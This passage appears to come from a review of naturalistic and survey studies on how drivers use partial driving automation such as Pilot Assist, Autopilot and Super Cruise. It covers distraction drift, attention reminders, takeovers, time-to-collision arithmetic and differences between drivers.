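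The table shows the share of time drivers spent on visual-manual tasks and the total hours of Pilot Assist use the team analyzed for each group.

| Group and period | Manual driving | Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
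| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were cautious at first and did fewer other tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. By the second half of the month, they did more of them with Pilot Assist on. Drivers in group C spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks from the start, and this hardly changed.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that is true only of the second half of the month. Over the whole month, with each half weighted by hours driven, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time on distracting tasks, compared with 14% of its manual driving time. Group B spent about 11% and 12%.

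The most striking numbers also come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of one hour, or just under four minutes in total among ten people, compared with about half a minute in the first half. For this group, the follow-up reports an odds ratio of 17.4 for Pilot Assist against manual driving in the second half, and 9.6 for Pilot Assist in the second half against the first. The "17 times" in the correction therefore probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, as the first announcement's figure of 12 did, rather than the end of the month with the beginning. The estimate of 17.4 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 88.

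Some of the apparent drift might come from drivers who stopped using the system. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then decided against it. Suppose two drivers each use it for an hour in the first half of the trial, one doing other tasks 2% of the time and the other 20%, for an average of 11%. If the careful driver then stops using it, the average rises to 20%, even though the other driver behaves the same as before. The team's statistical models accounted for repeated observations of the same person, but that may not remove this effect completely.

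Tiredness from long trips is a less likely explanation. The average trip included only 13 minutes of the highway driving the team analyzed, and drivers who tire during a trip should do so in the first week as well as the fourth.

### Why group C might have been different

Group C differed from the other groups in at least three ways, and nine drivers are too few to separate them.

The first update, in June 2017, came between groups A and B. A researcher who drove the cars noticed that the steering stayed on in places where it used to switch off, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The second update, in July 2018, came before group C and strengthened the reminders to hold the wheel, with a red icon and pulsing tones. We would expect stronger reminders to reduce distraction, not increase it, although they only prompted drivers to hold the wheel, not to watch the road.

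The training also differed between groups. Groups A and B heard mainly about where the systems work and what their limits are, then tried them with a researcher in the car. Group C heard about the benefits and watched the researcher use the systems before trying them. This training could easily have encouraged group C to relax, because in the experiments at Chemnitz and Virginia Tech, what people heard beforehand affected how much they trusted the automation and whether they took their hands off the wheel.

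The researchers recruited group C differently, asking for at least 100 miles of highway driving a week. Its nine members averaged two hours of Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If drivers adapt according to hours of use, group C could have gone through the same change as the others within a few days, and splitting the month into halves would have hidden it. The published paper also suggests that a lot of driving on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner. But people who drive a lot on highways may also be more inclined to use a phone while driving.

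Groups A and B are easier to compare because they had the same training and recruitment. Both became more distracted, despite the update between them. With Pilot Assist on, group A's drivers handled their phones and took their hands off the wheel more. Group B's drivers almost never did either in the second half, but they spent 24% of the time eating, drinking or grooming themselves, up from 1% at first. The 24% figure again comes from little more than half an hour of driving.

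Group C's drivers spent a quarter of their Pilot Assist time using a phone or the car's controls, but less than 1% manipulating a phone, for example by texting. For much of the rest of that quarter, they were probably just holding a phone. The coders recorded hands and tasks but not gaze, so we don't know how long these drivers looked away from the road.

### Attention reminders in a Tesla

In the other trial, Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) on Autopilot, far more automated driving than in the Volvo study. The car issued 3,858 alerts over that distance, or about one every three miles.

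At the time, Autopilot monitored driver engagement only through the steering wheel and its controls. Its first reminder was silent, with an icon, a message and a flashing blue light on the center screen. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which researchers call a lockout.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
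|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers got 26% more first-stage reminders per mile in the fourth week than in the first, but 64% fewer alerts that escalated past that stage. Only 72 alerts escalated during the month. Lockouts also became rarer, although one driver had 12 of the 16.

Reminders alone are a poor measure of attention because the system often failed to detect hands on the wheel. Among the first-stage reminders that coders could judge, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel just before 52% of them. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. If those percentages apply to all the reminders, the rate of reminders that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. The total rose only 26% because reminders to drivers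 who were already holding the wheel became less common.

The team also examined what drivers did from ten seconds before each first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of this time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent on non-driving activities and the share spent looking down or over the shoulder each rose by 9 points. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

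Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the sequence of alerts worked, mostly within the first week or so, and fitted other activities into what the team calls "windows of opportunity." According to Mueller's team, Atwood, Guo and Blanco of Virginia Tech had earlier observed, in *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (2019), that after fairly little exposure people can develop an internal timer for when reminders start.

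The drivers also seem to have learned that the first reminder had no serious consequences and that they still had time to respond once it appeared. An internal timer alone can't explain why they got more reminders, because someone who knew exactly when the first reminder was due could respond just before it and would then get fewer.

The evidence is also less clear for the claim in the paper's abstract that drivers reacted faster. First-stage reminders were about 0.4 seconds shorter in week 4 than in week 1, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks.

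The reminders themselves drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it. Their time looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. The takeover message on the instrument panel had a similar effect on drivers in the Gothenburg experiment.

### Complacency or learning the rules?

Reagan and colleagues favor complacency as an explanation for the gradual change in drivers' behavior in the Volvo, both in their first paper and in the follow-up. On this account, drivers use the system for a while without trouble, come to trust it and pay less attention. This fits several experiments in which trust ratings rose over repeated drives. But the team inferred complacency from the behavior it is supposed to explain. Although participants answered questions about technology at the start and end of the Volvo trials,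 the team did not relate trust to behavior.

The Tesla trial suggests that drivers learn which rules the car enforces and how soon. IIHS president David Harkey calls the results "a good reminder of the way people learn." He argues that if a car counts a small response every few seconds as paying attention, drivers will give only that response.

Escalated alerts fell by nearly two-thirds over the month. If complacency alone were at work, we would expect them to rise, because a driver who has stopped paying attention should also be slow to notice a silent reminder. Group B in the Volvo also fits the learning account quite well. Its drivers kept their hands on the wheel, which the car checked, while they ate and groomed themselves, which it did not. Group A fits less well, since its drivers let go of the wheel more often in a car that required them to hold it. But their version had milder warnings,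 so they may have learned that letting go for a few seconds had little consequence.

Both explanations can be true of the same driver. Drivers who have learned the alerts know how long they can look at a phone before the car alerts them, but they probably also need some trust in the steering before they want to look away. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the timing of the reminders without telling drivers. Drivers who had learned the old timing should trigger more escalated alerts for a while, because they would have to unlearn it and purely complacent drivers would not.

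Which explanation is right matters for safety. If drivers learn the rules efficiently, a carmaker can change their behavior by changing the rules. Mueller and colleagues suggest earlier reminders and quicker escalation but have not tested them. More reminders would do less for a driver who responds to each one promptly but doesn't think the road needs watching.

It is also unclear whether the Tesla drivers had become less safe by the fourth week. They had fewer long lapses of attention and more short ones. A long lapse is more dangerous than a short one, but IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The team coded behavior only around the alerts, so it can't tell how much of a whole trip drivers spent paying attention or compare this with manual driving.

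### After the first month

Four weeks may not be long enough for behavior to settle. First-stage reminders hardly increased between the third and fourth weeks and may have been starting to level off, but escalated alerts were still falling. In the Utah project, attention warnings increased over six to eight weeks, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. More frequent use is unlikely to explain the increase, because Cooper and colleagues found that drivers kept automation on for a fairly steady share of the time.

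Drivers also experience few serious failures in a month. The Tesla drivers averaged about 870 miles each on Autopilot. If the system failed dangerously once every 10,000 miles, only about one driver in twelve would have experienced such a failure. Drivers in the Virginia Tech experiment supervised more closely after a staged emergency, so a real one might reverse some of the drift. These trials don't show how many drivers would react that way, or for how long.

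Participants were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as its automation. In groups A and C, drivers did more visual-manual tasks in the second half of the month even when driving by hand, so Pilot Assist did not cause all of the change. Owners also get over the novelty of a new car, but over the following years their habits can become fixed, their driving skills can decline, and software updates can change what the system does. Mueller and colleagues write that MIT is now recording Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods to find out whether the pattern in week 4 lasts.

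## Takeovers recorded on public roads

Most takeovers on public roads are routine, unlike the emergencies in a simulator. For example, a driver who wants to take the next exit brakes for the ramp, which switches the automation off. The car gives no warning, and the driver may have known about the exit for half a minute. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) points out that drivers begin more real-world takeovers than systems do, but most researchers have studied the ones systems begin.

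Everyday takeovers have no takeover request that researchers could measure response times from, so studies of them mostly examine why they happen and what drivers and cars do in the seconds before and after the automation switches off.

### Who starts a takeover, and why

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* reports that MIT researchers have grouped drivers' reasons for taking over as strategic, maneuver or control. Taking an exit would be strategic, because it follows from the route. Passing a truck would be a maneuver, and moving the car away from a lane line would be control. Pnina Gershon, who led one of the MIT studies, was surprised by how often control switched between driver and car, according to Dalgaard (2021) in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*.

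*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) draws on interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the reasons Tesla drivers have given in interviews, such as harsh braking, getting stuck behind a slow vehicle, and ramps or merges that didn't seem to suit the system. Other reasons are unrelated to how well the car drives. In a survey for *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 68% of respondents said they switched the automation off when driving was fun, but only 22% did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy.

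In their 2026 study, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou of the University of South Florida counted what drivers were doing in a much larger set of takeovers. They used ADAS-TO, a public dataset of 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switches off.

| What was happening | Clips | Share |
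|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction. Many Level 2 systems can't do these things by themselves, so a driver who takes over to do them is using the system as intended. The shares are approximate. When the team relabeled 325 clips without looking at the original labels, 79% matched.

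The drivers recorded their trips with openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that runs on a device mounted on the windshield. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the car's factory system was in control and the device only recorded. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the dataset, with 15,659 clips from four experienced drivers, an existing public dataset, and volunteers from online forums and user groups. Ten drivers supplied 40% of the clips, while the median driver supplied 15 clips. People who buy and install such a device probably know more about automation than most car owners, and they may be quicker to notice when it is performing poorly.

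In that version, drivers' first action was braking in 39.6% of takeovers, steering in 25.3% and accelerating in 13.5%. In another 7.9%, they did more than one of these at once. The remaining 13.7% had no driver input around the switch-off, so Wang and colleagues attributed them to the system. But a driver can also cancel the automation with a button, without braking, steering or accelerating, so we can't tell from these figures how many takeovers the car began.

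### Sorting takeovers by how the car moved

Yang and colleagues analyzed recordings of eight men driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight driving Teslas with Autopilot. They used a clustering algorithm to group takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the automation switched off, including its speed, braking and steering.

| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Average speed | Autopilot | Average speed |
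|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 101 km/h | 324 | 102 km/h |
| Braking | 52 | 93 km/h | 119 | 83 km/h |
| Accelerating | 12 | 39 km/h | 42 | 42 km/h |
| Evasive maneuver | 7 | 20 km/h | 25 | 29 km/h |
| Right swerve | none | | 14 | 22 km/h |

In a normal takeover, the driver hardly changed speed or direction. Braking takeovers mostly seem to have been planned too. When an exit followed within a minute, drivers reached it about 15 seconds after a braking takeover, compared with 30 seconds after a normal one with Super Cruise and 22 seconds with Autopilot. When no exit followed a braking takeover, drivers usually had to slow down a lot soon after, often for traffic.

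The other types happened at low speed, close behind other vehicles. In the ten seconds before an accelerating takeover, Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 19 km/h, compared with 5 km/h before a normal one. Yang and colleagues think drivers may have disliked the strong braking. For Autopilot, they suggest the reason was large steering movements by the system.

The term "evasive maneuver" may be misleading. In the seven Super Cruise cases, drivers turned the wheel by only about 10 degrees to each side at 20 km/h, which could easily happen in stop-and-go traffic. The algorithm sorted takeovers by motion, not by whether there was anything to avoid. Some of the right swerves may also have been ordinary right turns.

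*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), an earlier analysis of 98 trips by two Autopilot drivers, concluded that even small steering movements and changes of speed cause switch-offs. But Autopilot's lane centering switches off when the driver steers, so some of this steering may have been the takeover itself.

### When Super Cruise stops steering

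Takeovers that the car initiates are less common but easier to time. Gershon and colleagues found 265 in 5,514 miles (8,874 km) of driving with Super Cruise, or about one every 21 miles. The number per driver ranged from none to 52. The reasons included roadworks, system failures, and drivers accelerating beyond what ACC's brakes could handle.

The team analyzed 187 of these events in detail. In 89% of them, Super Cruise dropped to ACC alone, so the car still controlled its speed. The table shows where drivers looked in the five seconds before and after the system began to switch off.

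| Share of glances | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 83% | 68% |
| Instrument panel | 8% | 27% |
| Lap, phone or center screen | 5% | 2% |

Drivers put other activities aside but turned their attention to the instrument panel instead of the road. The 85th-percentile duration of their glances at the road fell from about 6.6 seconds to 1.8 seconds. Glances away from the road did not get longer, but drivers shifted their gaze 44% more often.

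Gershon and colleagues think drivers looked at the panel to find out why the automation had switched off or to check what was still on. Checking makes sense when only one function has stopped, because a driver who doesn't check may be wrong about whether the car is still controlling its speed. A clearer signal could make some of these glances unnecessary. Drivers who switch the automation off themselves already know why it happened, so they may have less reason to look.

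MIT has separately studied cases in which drivers switch Autopilot off themselves, starting with *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020). *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, from the same team, models drivers' glances around the time of 290 such switch-offs. It covers only non-critical situations, so it is a reference for normal behavior but not for emergencies.

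Drivers took over from Super Cruise in 2.4 seconds on average if both hands were off the wheel, and in 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. Each time runs from the system's request until the driver steered firmly enough to change the state of the automation. The times therefore include steering as well as any reach for the wheel, and they don't measure how soon a driver would brake for an obstacle.

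Super Cruise also keeps steering until the driver takes over. The car therefore stayed in its lane while the driver was responding, and a driver who took 2.4 seconds had time to look around first. If the steering had stopped at once, drivers might have responded faster, but any delay would have been more dangerous.

The difference of 0.6 seconds, or about 19 meters at 70 mph (113 km/h), is roughly what we might expect if drivers have to move a hand to the wheel. But drivers chose for themselves whether to keep their hands on the wheel, and some may have put a hand there because they had seen the roadworks coming, which would also have helped them take over faster.

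These averages are in the same range as the simulator results, but they shouldn't be taken as the standard takeover time for real roads. In the company records that Liang and colleagues cite, average times ranged from 0.83 seconds at one company to 3.10 seconds at another.

### Closing in on the car ahead

Wang and Zhou's main analysis covered 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or continued to follow another car. It excluded turns, lane changes and stops at junctions. Reviewers watched the video of every takeover.

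In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off, partly because pressing the brake usually switches it off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In the earlier version of the dataset, 62% of clips had just ten readings per second, which is too few to time such a short interval accurately. Still, the switch-off is a bad starting point for measuring reaction time, because in most cases the driver has already reacted by then.

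The team then looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (TTC) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Because this timing comes from an average curve, it doesn't measure how long a typical driver took to react.

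The team estimated that half of these conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as over once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, for at least a second. The estimate is uncertain because the equipment lost track of the vehicle ahead in 772 of the 2,031 cases.

The data don't show that drivers made things worse by taking over, because nobody knows what the automation would have done if it had stayed on. Drivers also tend to take over when a gap is already closing, and time to collision can keep falling for a while even if they respond well.

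### Why TTC can fall while the driver is braking

TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. The gap shrinks at the closing speed, and braking reduces the closing speed at a rate called the relative deceleration, which is how much harder the driver is braking than the vehicle ahead. If we write s for the gap, c for the closing speed and b for the relative deceleration, the quotient rule from calculus gives

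rate of change of TTC = (−c × c + s × b) ÷ c² = −1 + (s × b) ÷ c²

The −1 means that TTC falls by one second every second if nobody brakes. Braking slows this fall through the second term, and TTC rises only when b exceeds c² ÷ s.

Suppose the gap is 30 meters and is closing at 10 meters per second. TTC is 3 seconds, and it will rise only if the relative deceleration exceeds

10² ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 m/s²

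If the driver waits one second before braking, the gap shrinks to 20 meters, TTC falls to 2 seconds, and the threshold rises to 5 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is braking at 3 m/s², the driver must then brake at more than 8 m/s² for TTC to rise, which is close to the limit for many cars.

Avoiding a collision takes a relative deceleration of c² ÷ 2s, half of what it takes to make TTC rise at once. In the first example, the required deceleration is about 1.7 m/s². The table shows what happens if the driver starts braking 30 meters away with a steady relative deceleration of 2 m/s².

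| Time | Gap | Closing speed | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3.00 s |
| 1 s | 21 m | 8 m/s | 2.63 s |
| 2 s | 14 m | 6 m/s | 2.33 s |
| 3 s | 9 m | 4 m/s | 2.25 s |
| 4 s | 6 m | 2 m/s | 3.00 s |
| 5 s | 5 m | 0 m/s | none |

Time to collision (TTC) falls for the first 2.8 seconds, even though this driver brakes hard enough from the start to avoid a collision. It may fall for longer in practice, because drivers take time to press the pedal fully.

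The 78.5% figure is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and how low TTC gets matters more. In the earlier version of the dataset, the median TTC at takeover was 14.9 seconds when the gap was closing. Only 285 of the 15,659 clips (1.8%) had a TTC below 3 seconds or less than 0.8 seconds of driving time to the vehicle ahead.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more critical takeovers, selected for signs such as low time to collision (TTC), hard braking or sharp steering. In 43% of these, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. TTC afterwards fell below 2 seconds in 40% of the rapid-closing cases. In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, a vehicle visible ahead in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. These could be silent failures, but the recordings can't show whether the factory system also missed the vehicle.

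Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine images from the 285 critical clips. In 59% of the clips, it found a useful visual cue, such as brake lights ahead, at least three seconds before the takeover. A warning based on such cues might have helped, but brake lights are also visible in many situations that end harmlessly. Since the team examined only critical cases, we don't know how many false alarms such a warning would give.

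### Looming and the decision to take over

Drivers can see the image of the vehicle ahead growing, which is called looming, but they can't see TTC directly. A common measure of looming, described in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), is the rate at which the image grows divided by its current size. For a vehicle straight ahead, this is approximately the closing speed divided by the gap, or one divided by TTC. If a 30-meter gap is closing at 10 meters per second, looming is about 0.33 per second, so the image is growing at a rate of a third of its size per second. At 60 meters and the same closing speed, looming would be half that.

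*Knowing When to Move* (2026) reports that in recordings of real rear-end conflicts, when drivers began to brake depended on looming rather than a fixed delay. If the same is true of takeovers, a driver has no single "takeover time" that applies across situations. Looming doesn't fully explain when drivers brake, though. An early model, which assumed that drivers brake once enough looming has built up, predicted braking too early behind stationary vehicles. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) suggests that looming matters most in urgent situations, while drivers rely more on relative speed in routine following.

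Wang and Zhou used looming to test whether drivers take over when the car brakes less than a person would. They first fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. In meters and seconds, it is

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^(−0.22) × looming

with a delay of about a third of a second. For a car doing 20 meters per second in the 30-meter example, the model gives braking of about 4.6 m/s². At 60 meters with the same closing speed, it gives only 2.0.

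They then applied the model to the period before the takeover. Starting from the car's actual position and speed, they simulated one second of human braking and compared the resulting looming with the actual looming. If the actual looming was greater, they called the difference excess looming. For example, if the model predicts a closing speed of 4.0 meters per second at a gap of 40 meters, but the car is closing at 4.4, excess looming is 0.01 per second.

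The test covered 1,887 episodes in which a car under automation began closing on another vehicle. The automation switched off within three seconds in 308 of them. For each additional 0.01 of excess looming, the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher, after adjusting for factors such as closing speed and looming itself. The result was almost the same when the outcome was the driver's first pedal press instead of the switch-off.

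This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car lets a gap close faster than they would. But excess looming improved predictions only slightly. Given two moments, one of them just before a switch-off, a model without excess looming correctly identified that moment 75.6% of the time. Adding excess looming raised this to 76.5%. When set to raise a false alarm in about 5% of the comparison episodes, the model with excess looming detected 48% of the takeovers, and only 29% at least a second ahead.

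The model of human braking is based on drivers who had just taken over, often because something bothered them. They may brake harder than people who have been driving by hand all along, which would make the automation look slower than it is. ADAS-TO also has no video of the driver. When a gap closed quickly and nobody took over, the driver may have been watching and trusting the car to brake, or looking at a phone.

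## Surveys of owners and differences between drivers

Video can show that a driver looked at a phone, but researchers have to ask drivers whether they thought it was safe. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 American owners in 2021. About a third regularly used GM's Super Cruise, a third Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and a third Tesla's Autopilot. Of the three, only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

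### What owners think is safe

The table shows the share of owners who called each activity safe with the system on and, in parentheses, the share who called it safe with the system off.

| Activity | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 60% (2%) | 14% (2%) | 32% (3%) |
| Watching videos | 17% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 16% (3%) |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 76% (9%) | 27% (5%) | 36% (4%) |
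| Both hands off for more than a few seconds | 52% (1%) | 8% (3%) | 29% (2%) |

Almost nobody thought it was safe to text while driving without automation. Many owners therefore know the danger but believe the automation protects them from it. Super Cruise users were also more likely to approve of looking away from the road than of taking their hands off the wheel, although their system lets them take their hands off but not look away.

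Owners reported a similar pattern in their own behavior. With the system on, 49% of Super Cruise users, 44% of Autopilot users and 19% of ProPILOT users said they texted at least sometimes, compared with 14%, 18% and 10% with it off. 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users said they were comfortable letting the car drive while they didn't watch the road. Most of those who were comfortable were thinking of free-flowing highways.

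Nearly half of Autopilot users (48%) said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene suddenly, about twice the share in the other two groups. Yet Autopilot users were far more comfortable than ProPILOT users with not watching the road. The groups differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether experiencing a system's limits makes drivers more careful.

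### Reminders are popular, lockouts less so

Most owners had received an attention reminder, and only about a fifth of them found it at least somewhat annoying. More than half of all owners called reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention.

Among owners who had been doing a secondary task when a reminder came, about a third of Autopilot and ProPILOT users said they now did such tasks less often. Only 7% of Super Cruise users said so, while 10% said they did them more often. A few owners had got around the monitoring, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

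Super Cruise and Autopilot can also lock out a driver who ignores the reminders. In the survey, 44% of Super Cruise users and 39% of Autopilot users said that their system had shut off and would not turn back on. These figures are probably too high, since 20 of the 165 people who reported a lockout described ordinary switch-offs, such as those caused by bad weather or their own steering. About half of those who reported a lockout were at least somewhat annoyed by it. This fits the month-long Tesla trial, in which drivers tolerated more and more first reminders but learned to respond before the alerts escalated.

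### Trust over six to eight weeks

People who buy a car with automation may have trusted it from the start. The Utah participants were all new to Level 2, and Strayer and colleagues gave them the same questionnaire four times. Answers ran from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning complete trust or agreement. The table covers the 20 people who answered it all four times.

| Question or statement | Start | End |
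|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust the automation? | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| It reduces the stress of driving | 2.85 | 3.50 |
| I do more unrelated activities with it on | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| I am totally focused on the road | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| I am not comfortable using it without close monitoring | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| I let my thoughts wander | 3.30 | 3.30 |

All of these trends except the last were statistically significant. The rise in trust was fairly large, about 0.8 times the standard deviation of participants' first answers. Trust had not clearly leveled off, whereas Beggiato and colleagues found that trust in ACC leveled off after five drives.

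Participants reported both focusing more on the road and doing more unrelated activities. They may have felt that they could manage both, or they may have given the answer they thought a safety researcher would like. Strayer and colleagues write in their summary that drivers became more comfortable letting their minds wander, but the ratings for wandering thoughts did not change. They were already fairly high at the start, and in the final questionnaire 69% of participants agreed that their minds tended to wander with the automation on.

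### Seventeen people who rarely drive by hand

People in interviews can raise topics that a questionnaire leaves out. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for at least six months. Fifteen of them used it at least 90% of the time. They were interviewed between March and July 2024, so they described older versions of the software.

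Several drivers found long trips less tiring. Two used the words "less draining," and another had driven about one mile by hand on a 600-mile trip. But one driver had fallen asleep on the highway, and another said that on a long drive you could "zone out" and forget you were driving.

Some participants had also lost confidence in their own driving. One felt nervous when switching back to manual control. This could be an early sign of the decline Bainbridge predicted in skills that operators no longer use, or just unfamiliarity, because someone can feel nervous and still drive well. One participant sometimes turned the system off "just to stay sharp."

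Supervising the car in the city sounded harder. One driver compared it to babysitting. Another, who had passed through the same intersections about a hundred times, said the car handled them the same way 98 times and then did something different. Such rare changes are hard to guard against because a driver who has seen 50 good crossings in a row has good reason to relax before the next one. Software updates add to the problem, and one participant described having to rebuild trust after each one.

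### How far to believe the answers

In the owner survey, 10% of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes with the system on, and 6% said they slept at least sometimes while driving with it off. The second figure is hard to take literally, because some people probably misread the question, answered carelessly or were joking. If one person in twenty answers like that, about 5% of drivers will seem to do almost anything on the survey. Small percentages therefore mean little, but such answers at this rate can't explain a gap like 60% against 14%.

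The survey method may also have affected the answers. Ninety percent of the Super Cruise users answered by phone, compared with a third of the Autopilot users. People may be less willing to admit to an interviewer that they watch videos while driving, which could be why few Super Cruise users reported it. This can't explain why so many of them called texting safe, since embarrassment should have made them less likely to say so.

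Drivers can also misreport their behavior without meaning to. The Utah participants increasingly agreed that they did more activities unrelated to driving with automation on. Cameras in their cars showed these activities increasing over the weeks, but no more with automation than without it. Drivers may notice what they do while the car is steering and forget that they do the same things when driving without automation. Owners who report in surveys that they text more with Autopilot on could be making the same mistake.

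The people who answer these surveys are also a selected group. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli excluded 256 people who never or almost never used their system, who are the owners most likely to distrust it. Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 17 people through social media and then through other participants, and at least eight of them were working or retired doctors, engineers, software developers or professors. Strayer and colleagues write that people who have paid for automation may want to justify the expense.

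The survey also cannot show whether Super Cruise makes people relaxed about texting or attracts people who already are. Super Cruise users were older, with 61% aged 55 or over, compared with 31% of Autopilot users. Such differences may have influenced the answers, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

### Older drivers

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, but only six of the studies they reviewed compared age groups, such as people of about 20 and about 70. One of the six compared 18-year-olds with 37-year-olds, a much smaller age gap. With so few comparisons, their statistical test could detect an effect only if all six studies found a difference in the same direction.

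Across all the collected experiments, groups with a higher average age took slightly longer to take back control. The correlation was 0.22, so age accounted for about 5% of the variation in average takeover times. Even this weak correlation may be misleading, because older people more often took part in experiments with high-quality simulators, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

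Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when there is no hurry. They may also get less absorbed in secondary tasks. A 70-year-old who reacts half a second later than a 30-year-old, but looks up half a second sooner, would have the same takeover time. This compensation would fail when caution gives no advantage, for example if both drivers are already watching the road when a hazard suddenly appears.

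*Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), a later simulator experiment, found that older drivers only partly compensated for their age. In it, 42 people with an average age of 65 and 40 with an average age of 37 used partial automation and met hazards after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes. The older drivers spent less time looking at secondary tasks and were less drowsy, but they still took longer to take over, made harsher maneuvers and kept less steadily to their lane. Secondary tasks also led to more collisions, so avoiding them is still worthwhile.

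We know least about the oldest drivers. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80, who might gain the most from a car that does some of the driving.

### Sex and experience

Strayer and colleagues found no differences between men and women on almost all their questionnaire measures. But they studied only 18 men and 12 women, aged 18 to 55 (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023). With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which would be very large. Most studies of Tesla drivers include only one or two women, too few to compare with men.

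The effect of driving experience is also unclear. Experience usually increases with age, so researchers have to separate the two. Decades of practice at spotting trouble early could offset an older driver's slower reactions, and a comparison of age groups would then show no difference even though both effects were real. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies of age also measure years of driving.

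Experience with automation has clearer effects. Drivers take over about a second faster after they have done it once, but after weeks of use, drivers in the Volvo and Tesla trials looked away from the road or took their hands off the wheel more. Experienced users may therefore be better at taking over but less likely to be watching when they need to.

### Initial trust and personality

The Utah project found no sign that people who trusted automation from the start supervised it less. Trust before the first drive correlated at 0.07 with how much participants later said they did other things, and at 0.00 with how much their minds wandered. Strayer and colleagues found this surprising, since much research assumes that trust is vital to how people use automation.

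With about 30 people, though, a correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.4, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

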